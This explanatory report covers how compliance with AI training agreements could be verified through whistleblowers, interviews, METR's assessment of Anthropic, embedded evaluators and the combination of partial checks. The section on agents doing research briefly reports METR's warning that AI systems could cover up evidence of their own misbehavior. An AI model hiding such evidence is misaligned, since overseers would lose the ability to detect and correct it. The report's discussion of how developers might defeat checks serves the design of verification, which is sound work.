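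FlashProve can prove that a particular model answered every question in a test, but not that the developer has no better model. To find out which models exist, the verifier has to match the declared models to the chip-hours that produced them, or ask the people who use the models.

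## Evidence from staff, documents and auditors inside the company

The people who ordered a training run usually know why the model was built, which can't be learned from its weights. Their plans, budgets and messages are the most direct evidence of intent because they record the decision. In the earlier example, the product model and the research model had similar data and test scores, but the product model's plan contained a sales forecast, while the research model's plan listed internal teams waiting for access.

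A developer can also shape or withhold this evidence more easily than any other kind. Writing a misleading project description takes a few minutes, while faking a power reading takes equipment and skill. Staff can leave the real purpose unwritten, and lawyers can hold back privileged documents. A plan that matches the declared purpose is therefore weak evidence that the declaration is true, since a dishonest developer would show one too. Developers have no reason to invent a plan that contradicts their declaration, so finding one is strong evidence that the declaration is false.

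Documents are stronger evidence if they predate the inspection or if the company has spent money on them. A developer could hand over fingerprints of its plans before a run, as it does with data and code for re-execution, so that it can't rewrite them afterwards. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking whether the company's cash flows are consistent and whether its claims are plausible. For example, a major AI company that reported using $1 billion of compute for weather simulations would look suspicious. They regard both checks as supplements because people can forge documents, though forgery is riskier when any employee who notices it can report it.

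### Who would know about a violation

Large AI projects involve many people. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and these lists probably leave out most data-center and supplier staff. Baker and colleagues work out who would know about each kind of violation:

| Violation | People who might know |
|---|---|
| A false declaration, or a declared run that breaks the rule | researchers and engineers on the run; executives and officials who ordered it; anyone who worked on defeating the technical checks |
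| An undeclared run on a known cluster | the same groups, plus the cluster's managers |
| A hidden cluster | the same groups, plus builders, guards and maintenance crews; suppliers of chips and power; finance, purchasing and legal staff |

A hidden cluster is the violation that the most people would know about, and it is also the one that compute accounting handles worst. Many of these people would know only that the building exists, but that may be enough for the verifier to start an inspection.

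### How interviews and whistleblower programs would work

Besides whistleblowers who report a violation deliberately, staff may reveal one by accident in interviews. If a verifier separately asks five engineers what happened in the third week of a run, their details have to agree for a false account to hold up. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

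Whistleblowers need a safe way to reach the verifier. Encrypted messages don't protect someone whose computer the employer has compromised or whose desk is on camera. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay equally long, so the length of a visit wouldn't identify the whistleblower. Sending every employee would be impractical for suppliers such as TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, so the verifier would concentrate on the most relevant people. It would use publications, social media and questions about their work to confirm that the developer had sent the right ones.

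An employee can help without knowing that anything is wrong. The developer could put its declarations on a computer in a supervised room, where the employee reads the parts about their own work. Representatives of both sides watch from where they can't see the screen. If the declarations describe a cluster as idle in March and the employee trained a model on it then, the employee can say so. The verifier takes a fingerprint of the declarations to confirm that the developer showed its staff the same version it gave everyone else.

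Both sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose. An employee could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but not hand over models, data or code. The verifier's questions would also come from an agreed list, so staff could tell the developer if the verifier was trying to obtain trade secrets.

To encourage reports, Baker and colleagues suggest staff training, a culture that treats reporting as legitimate, asylum for people at risk, and financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that their tips lead to, and reported about $600 million in awards for 2023.

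### Loyalty, secrecy and false reports

Suppose 100 people know about a violation and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 87 percent. With ten people, it is 18 percent. A developer can therefore greatly lower the risk of being reported by dividing the work so that few people understand it. People also don't decide independently. A state that selects loyal staff, watches them closely and punishes their families makes all of them less likely to report. Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether rewards and protection could overcome a determined effort of this kind.

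False reports are a smaller problem. Rewards could tempt employees to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only after someone has independently confirmed the allegation. Employees will also sometimes make honest mistakes. For example, an engineer who sees only part of a project might mistake permitted fine-tuning for a forbidden run. If one in 1,000 employees makes a mistaken report each year, a compliant company with 5,000 employees will produce about five a year.

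The verifier can test an employee's report with little effort if it is specific. Re-running randomly chosen segments of the training run would probably miss a single false segment, but an employee who names the right day can show the verifier where to look.

### Legal protection

California's SB 53 has protected some potential whistleblowers since January 2026. Frontier developers may not silence or punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

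However, the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on an undeclared run would often have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct. An electrician who works for a supplier is in an even weaker position. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive also covers people who work for contractors and suppliers.

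These laws do little to protect employees who report broken voluntary promises. An employee who reported that Anthropic had broken its 14-day promise would be clearly protected only if the company had also broken a law, such as California's ban on materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

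METR saw far more than outsiders normally do. Its list, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute in each area of work, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and internal analyses. METR also held about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. In a pilot that spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

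The internal records showed which models existed. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. A dishonest developer could still leave a model out of such records.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate from benchmarks alone was 1.9 times, but ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the statistical assumptions. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate subjective and substantially uncertain.

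Staff were less useful as judges of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and found that the company's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Engineers can probably report much more reliably on whether a run took place than on how much it sped up research.

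**The private version of an Anthropic report** gave a more precise estimate of how much AI had accelerated the company's research than outsiders could see. In August, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement wasn't clearly false, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold.

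### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

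According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. In a fuller explanation reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The argument is reasonable for training methods, but a company could use it to withhold almost anything important about its research, and readers can't judge whether Anthropic did so here.

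Outsiders can check parts of the analysis based on published benchmark scores and read METR's table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But they can't retrace how METR got from the redacted evidence to its conclusions. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together, so another competent team might have reached a different figure.

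In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. She worked at METR at the time but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks companies don't yet make structured claims about loss of control that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Her argument applies less to a narrow claim such as "we trained nothing above 10²⁶ FLOP", which an auditor could clearly confirm or refute without publishing the evidence. Even then, the answer would be more credible if a second team with the same access also checked the claim. Alternatively, Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

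### Evaluators who stay

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would make such access permanent. Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders employee-like access to verify its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

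By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. This is separate from the assessment described above, which began before Amodei's proposal. The METR employees have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Not knowing the architecture makes it harder to verify the size of a run, since the number of operations per token depends on it. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

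OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

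Unlike a single review, a permanent team can read a plan before the run starts and see months later who uses the model. It hears casual conversations that nobody prepared for an inspection, and could notice if researchers started using a new model during the 14 days when Anthropic has promised they won't. A single review has a known end date, so the developer can prepare for it, and its findings go out of date soon after the reviewers leave.

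But six people can read only a fraction of what a frontier company writes. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. Krell objects that banks get teams with rotating staff and decades of procedure. Bank inspectors also have legal powers, whereas METR has access only by agreement. With so few people, the evaluators should probably choose some projects at random instead of following whatever Anthropic brings up.

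### Independence when the company grants access

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Existing arrangements meet this standard to different degrees. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm whose AI business will evaluate its models, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says pooled or government money should fund such work in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

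More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September saying that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on the findings. These conditions would still allow a company to pay its evaluator an ordinary fee. An evaluator who hopes to renew a large contract has a reason to be lenient even if no payment depends on the findings.

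METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's reports is some evidence against that concern. But METR also depends on AI companies for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and CNA reports that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A law or an agreement that let someone else choose the evaluators and guaranteed their access would remove much of this pressure on them. METR has asked for private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

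### When agents do the research

Evidence from staff depends on people knowing what a company is doing, and AI agents could reduce the number of people who know. METR heard that AI was still speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. As each person runs more experiments, each experiment probably gets less human attention, even if nobody loses their job.

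Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken interviews and whistleblower programs but not make them useless, because executives, data-center workers and the people who supervise AI systems would probably remain. They also suggest training automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this training, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

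Agents may also leave better records than people do. A manager can explain a project to a colleague without leaving a record, but has to give an agent instructions that the company can log. If the log is complete, those instructions could become some of the best evidence of intent. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehavior, and called for companies to protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. A verifier who relies on agents' logs would therefore need to keep them out of reach of both the developer and the agents.

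## How much confidence several partial checks give together

A verifier might end up with a balanced compute account, power readings that fit the declared runs, several hundred matching segments and interviews that revealed no problems. Any of these results could be wrong. How much confidence they give together depends on whether they test the same claim and whether a single weakness could have produced all of them.

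Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, reviewed ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own use, and concluded that no single one is foolproof. They hoped that combined methods would cover one another's gaps, like stacked slices of Swiss cheese. This model comes from the study of accidents, which get through only if the holes happen to line up, but a developer who means to cheat will look for gaps that all the methods share.

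### Redundant checks and separate routes

Two checks are redundant if either could catch the same violation. If re-execution and interviews each have an 80 percent chance of exposing a false training record, and they fail independently, only 4 percent of false records get past both. Checks on different claims don't combine this way. For example, a power meter in a known cluster can't detect a run in a building the verifier doesn't know about.

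When a developer can cheat by several separate routes, the route with the lowest detection rate limits the overall rate, so a new check is most useful there. Suppose a verifier would catch 95 percent of false declarations, 90 percent of undeclared runs on known clusters and 40 percent of hidden clusters. A developer who knows these rates will build a hidden cluster. If the verifier can add one more independent check that catches half of all violations, using it on false declarations wouldn't help, but using it on hidden clusters would raise the overall rate from 40 to 70 percent. After three such checks, the rate for hidden clusters would reach 92.5 percent, and undeclared runs on known clusters would become the easiest route.

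A developer who doesn't know the detection rates might choose a route that the verifier is likely to catch. If it picked a route at random, the verifier would catch it 75 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting outsiders examine some details of the checks while keeping others secret. Secrecy probably helps less against a state with a good intelligence service.

Finding hidden clusters may well be the weakest part of verification in practice. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the problem into controlling known facilities, tracking new chips and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They argue that the third part fails first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, because a small facility looks much like any other building. Control of known facilities holds up because inspectors can cut the power to a whole building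 as a last resort, and tracking new chips holds up because so few factories make them.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. A cluster just below that size could complete a run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. A run at the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000 such chips for 90 days, which satellites should find. Other sources help but leave gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located the facilities for only 15 percent of them. It used public information and looked only for large sites, so a government could presumably do better.

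Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposed agreements and found that most of the agreements' focus is on facilities already under control. In the example above, that amounts to raising the 95 percent. However, the comparison covers only technical feasibility, and a technically simple measure, such as cutting the power to a rival state's data center, could be very hard to achieve diplomatically.

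### What three clean results are worth

Redundancy can be powerful, as an illustrative calculation shows. Before any checks, the verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a violation. It has three checks, each of which catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest developers. A clean result changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a violator passes ÷ chance that an honest developer passes)

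The odds of a violation before any checks are 1 to 9. Each clean result multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, which is a violator's chance of passing a check divided by an honest developer's. One clean result lowers the chance of a violation from 10 to 2.4 percent, and three independent clean results lower it to 0.12 percent. Out of 1,000 developers, 100 would be violators, and on average fewer than one of them would pass all three checks. About 656 of the 900 honest developers would also pass all three.

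Now suppose that a violator has a 10 percent chance of defeating all three checks at once, perhaps by compromising a computer that they share. This is a common-cause failure, and its effect is large:

| Clean results | Chance of a violation if the checks are independent | Chance with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 2 | 0.55 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 3 | 0.12 percent | 1.6 percent |
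| 4 | 0.03 percent | 1.7 percent |

After three clean results, a violation is about 13 times as likely with the shared weakness as without it. The weakness also means that the third clean result barely lowers the chance of a violation, and a fourth slightly raises it. This is because an honest developer has a 34 percent chance of setting off at least one of four alarms by accident, while a violator who has defeated the whole system sets off none. Halving the shared weakness to 5 percent would help much more than adding a fourth check, because it would lower the chance of a violation after three clean results from 1.6 to 0.9 percent.

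Confidence after the checks also depends on the starting estimate. A government that initially puts the chance of a violation at 50 percent would still put it at 13 percent after three clean results from checks with the shared weakness. Governments with different starting estimates can therefore accept the same measurements and still differ on whether to trust the developer.

These rates are invented, and the hardest to replace with a real figure is the chance that several checks fail together. The published experiments on power readings and re-execution each tested a single method. IFP proposes a contest that could start to provide the missing data. Teams would run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements, with prizes for breaking an agreement undetected and for proving that someone else had broken it. If the organisers used several checks at once, they could record which ones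 failed together.

### Weaknesses that checks share

Re-execution, data audits and evaluations can all run on the same trusted computers, because all three need access to the developer's secrets. Someone who compromised those computers could falsify all three results. Baker and colleagues stress that every technical check depends on the security of everything beneath it, from the verifier's own software down to the hardware. Among other remedies, they propose running the same computation on devices from different suppliers, so that a back door in one device produces a mismatch.

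Whistleblower programs, interviews and human intelligence also share a weakness, because all three depend on someone talking. Against a state that can keep its staff quiet, the three together might give little more assurance than one alone, although Baker and colleagues treat them as separate.

A developer can stop all the checks that rely on its permission on the same day. But the verifier would see this, and Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

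Checks combine best when a cheat would have to defeat each one in a completely different way. For example, a cheat would need engineering to fool a power meter, and loyalty or fear to keep staff quiet. The engineering also involves people who could report it. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design normally leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of approval. A secret change to the chips would therefore create new potential whistleblowers. In the calculation above, a good whistleblower program could lower the 10 percent chance that a cheat defeats everything at once, which would help more than adding another independent alarm.

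### Mutual support or a circle?

Compute accounting and re-execution depend on each other more directly, because each seems to rely on the other having already succeeded. Compute accounting should subtract only work that really took place, so it needs re-execution to confirm the developer's declarations. Re-execution is convincing only if the developer couldn't have faked the records, and Baker and colleagues propose using compute accounting to limit the compute available for faking them.

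This would be a circle if the verifier accepted the declarations because the account balanced, and accepted the account because the declarations looked right. A developer could then invent both. The way out is to start from a quantity that doesn't depend on the declarations, namely the number of chips and the hours they were active. Everything on the known clusters has to fit into that total, including any work spent on faking:

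largest possible hidden run = compute credited to the false declaration + tolerated remainder − cost of faking the records

In the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster, a declared run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP was credited with 41.7 million chip-hours, and a 5 percent remainder was 10.8 million. If that declaration is false and faking its records takes as much compute as the real training would have, the developer has only the remainder for undeclared training, enough for 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If faking takes a tenth as much compute, the developer has about 48 million chip-hours, enough for 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

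The two checks therefore support each other, provided that faking records takes a lot of compute. Neither check can establish this, so it has to be shown through mathematical analysis and determined attempts to forge records. Researchers have already found ways to forge records with less compute for one early scheme. Baker and colleagues add that the verifier must make sure that none of the declared work is an effort to fake records. The limit also assumes that the developer has no compute beyond what the account covers, so this pair needs a third check for hidden chips.

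Other dependencies are one-way. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored facility, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. If the tracking of new chips fails, the verifier has to keep searching indefinitely.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the checks into six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four claims a verifier has to check, including that the declarations are accurate and that there are no hidden clusters.

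| Layer | How it covers the four claims | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their work and test results; chips that refuse unapproved work make hidden clusters useless | Today's chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Copied traffic reveals what known clusters did; separate computers run the tests; inspectors track chips or lock servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
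| Physical sensors | Re-execution confirms declared work; power and similar readings help account for the rest; tests and chip tracking as for taps | Imprecise, with unsolved problems in the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff may reveal any kind of violation by accident | Depends on how well they can lie |
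| National intelligence | Agencies look for any kind of violation, with or without consent | Uncertain, and hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues write that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. Relying on one technical layer would still mean combining measures, because each contains several. The sensor layer, for instance, includes re-execution, evaluations, compute accounting and chip tracking. One layer gives the verifier one method of checking each claim, and a second layer adds a backup method for each.

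A second layer of checks helps against a developer who chooses the easiest route only if it covers every claim. If one layer catches 80 percent of violations of each claim, a second independent layer of the same quality raises the overall rate to 96 percent. But if the second layer doesn't check for hidden clusters, the developer can use one, and the chance of catching the violation stays at 80 percent.

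No technical layer has a "full version" yet, and nobody knows how reliable the layers based on people would be. A verifier who needs an answer now therefore has to draw on different layers to assemble the best available method for each claim.

The six layers are also not fully independent. Baker and colleagues describe only one off-chip method for testing whether declared work obeys the rule, so the taps and the sensors appear to share it. Chips that refuse unapproved work help against hidden clusters only after someone has found the factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means. The six layers would still provide a lot of redundancy, but less than six independent layers would.

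They also list 15 weaker methods that can support the layers. One comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites during construction to confirm that the buildings have no hidden rooms. These methods don't settle any of the four claims, but evading them can force a cheat to involve more people or hire an unusual contractor.

### Responding to unclear results

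More checks also mean more false alarms. In the illustrative case, an honest developer sets off at least one of the three alarms 27 percent of the time. The number of alarms makes a great difference to what the verifier should believe:

| Alarms from three independent checks | Honest developers with this result | Violators with this result | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.12 percent |
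| 1 | 24.3 percent | 9.6 percent | 4 percent |
| 2 | 2.7 percent | 38.4 percent | 61 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 51.2 percent | 98 percent |

One alarm and two clean results should lower the verifier's estimate of the chance of a violation below the initial 10 percent. If the verifier investigated only after two or more alarms, it would catch 90 percent of violators and investigate 3 percent of honest developers. These figures assume three equally good checks. A single alarm from a much more reliable check, such as a re-executed segment that fails on several different machines, should count for more.

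Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly burdensome responses to results that don't clearly show innocence or guilt. The verifier begins by asking for an explanation. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to handle such requests and clear up small misunderstandings quickly.

If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the verifier investigates the cluster, team or run. It might repeat more segments, interview more people or add new technical tests. If two alarms have put the chance of a violation at 61 percent, a closer check that catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest developers would usually settle the matter. A clean result would lower the chance to 7 percent, and another alarm would raise it above 99 percent. Investigations also take up developers' time, which gives honest developers a reason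 to keep good records.

The next step is to ask for more access than the agreement normally allows. A test that usually outputs only "pass" or "fail" might release a few kilobytes of detail. That is enough to help explain a problem and far too little to contain a large model's weights, though it could still reveal an algorithm. People could also read the declarations directly, first the developer's own employees and then, if necessary, the verifier's inspectors.

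In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, stopping 100,000 chips would cost about $4.8 million a day. A shutdown makes little sense after one weak alarm, but it might be reasonable if a dangerous run could finish before the investigation does.

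Finally, the other parties could impose part of a penalty, or threaten one, without complete proof. Otherwise, a developer could commit many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish, that add up to a large one. Such a penalty might still seem unfair to a developer who turns out to be honest.

### Three inspections or seven

Even a perfect set of checks might not produce an agreement. An August 2026 article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks drew this warning from the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from a natural tremor, so the two sides needed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never reached a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

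Sampling arithmetic helps explain why the number of inspections mattered. In an invented example, 10 of a year's 100 ambiguous tremors are secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53 percent chance. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors. The arithmetic doesn't determine what detection rate is enough. According to War on the Rocks, each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. Each inspection was also an opportunity for espionage, so adding inspections to reassure one side also exposed the other to more spying.

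The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because access that shows whether a rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that some weapons are easier to inspect than others. A missile silo is large, fixed and plainly military, but a fermentation tank can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

War on the Rocks places AI clusters between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers and a military program. Records detailed enough to confirm the size of a training run could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. Better AI increases this risk, because a rival could store reports that look harmless today and analyse them later with far stronger systems. The article therefore calls for "filterability",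 meaning that the inspected side should be able to confirm what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. It concludes that nobody yet knows whether this can be achieved against a hostile state.

With the shared weakness, a third clean result lowered the chance of a violation only from 1.8 to 1.6 percent. If the third check also gives a rival a new stream of data about military clusters, the developer will resist it, with good reason. A check on hidden clusters could be worth the same exposure, because it would strengthen verification where it is weakest.

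Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, regard the conflict between transparency and security as the central political problem for some AI agreements, but they also point out that new ways to verify missiles widened the political options late in the Cold War and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Governments have also accepted considerable exposure when they wanted an agreement enough. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk that the information would help an attacker.

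### What is ready now

Researchers disagree less about whether verification is ready than their summaries suggest. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss. Their plan needs special monitoring hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have checked and can use for confidential tests.

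Scher and Thiergart also think that the vast majority of methods need years of research, yet they consider many agreements feasible even at short notice, because inspectors who can enter a data center, count the chips and install cameras can replace much of the missing technology. If a state refuses to admit inspectors, it has to wait until the technology is developed.

Ansari finds a similar split among 20 hardware-related methods. Power monitoring, workload classification and physical inspection are available now, while the methods a treaty needs most, such as compute meters inside chips and proof of training, are still in research. The available methods aren't necessarily reliable, since a verifier with a power meter can still fail to catch a developer who has studied the detector.

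IFP estimated in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side of verification. It counted access to hardware among the main obstacles, since a single rack of advanced AI servers can cost over $3 million. It wants the US government and industry to form a consortium that would share test equipment and build a pilot data center where outsiders can verify the work.

Some pilots have begun. The engineering firm Amodo is building a re-execution system with network taps on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo expects verifiers to combine such systems with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Chinese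 and American researchers are also working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

### What a first regime should include

The most cautious proposal builds on existing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends developing checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. For example, inspectors could compare a buyer's declared use with its line of business, or audit how much capacity a cloud provider gives each customer. These checks would strengthen export controls immediately and test methods that a later AI agreement could use. But methods that work on buyers of exported chips may not work on a rival government that makes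 its own.

War on the Rocks suggests that the United States and China begin by declaring training runs above a compute threshold in advance and letting a joint body check the records, without having to limit the runs. Advance notice requires less trust than a cap, and a developer gains less by violating it. This arrangement would appeal mainly to countries that expect no lasting monopoly, because a leader who hopes for one has little reason to reveal its plans. According to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, and the United States proposed a way for them to notify each other of certain AI-related security incidents. Incident notifications would be a more modest step than declaring training runs, since incidents are easier to disclose than plans.

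Lifland would start with companies, using audited disclosures of how they divide their compute. This looks practical within one country, where IFP thinks enforcement may need no new technology because governments can rely on the threat of legal action. IFP expects that an agreement between rival states today would require large-scale inspections or data-center shutdowns, with intelligence agencies doing much of the checking.

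Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an ambitious halt to dangerous advances in AI, led by the United States and China. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but leave today's safe applications available. The research restrictions would be especially hard to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable.

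A halt is easier to check than a targeted limit in one respect. If no large training is allowed, the verifier doesn't have to work out what a run was for and can ask for idle chips to stay switched off. A warning system is also easier to check because it requires so little. The limits in between, which would allow some large runs and forbid others, depend most on technology that doesn't exist yet. IFP warns that, without better verification, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it.

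All of these plans depend on knowing where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and developers can spread a run over many buildings. Delay also harms tracking the most, because every chip that leaves the factory unrecorded is one more that someone will have to find later, whereas an auditor can start checking a company's records in any year.
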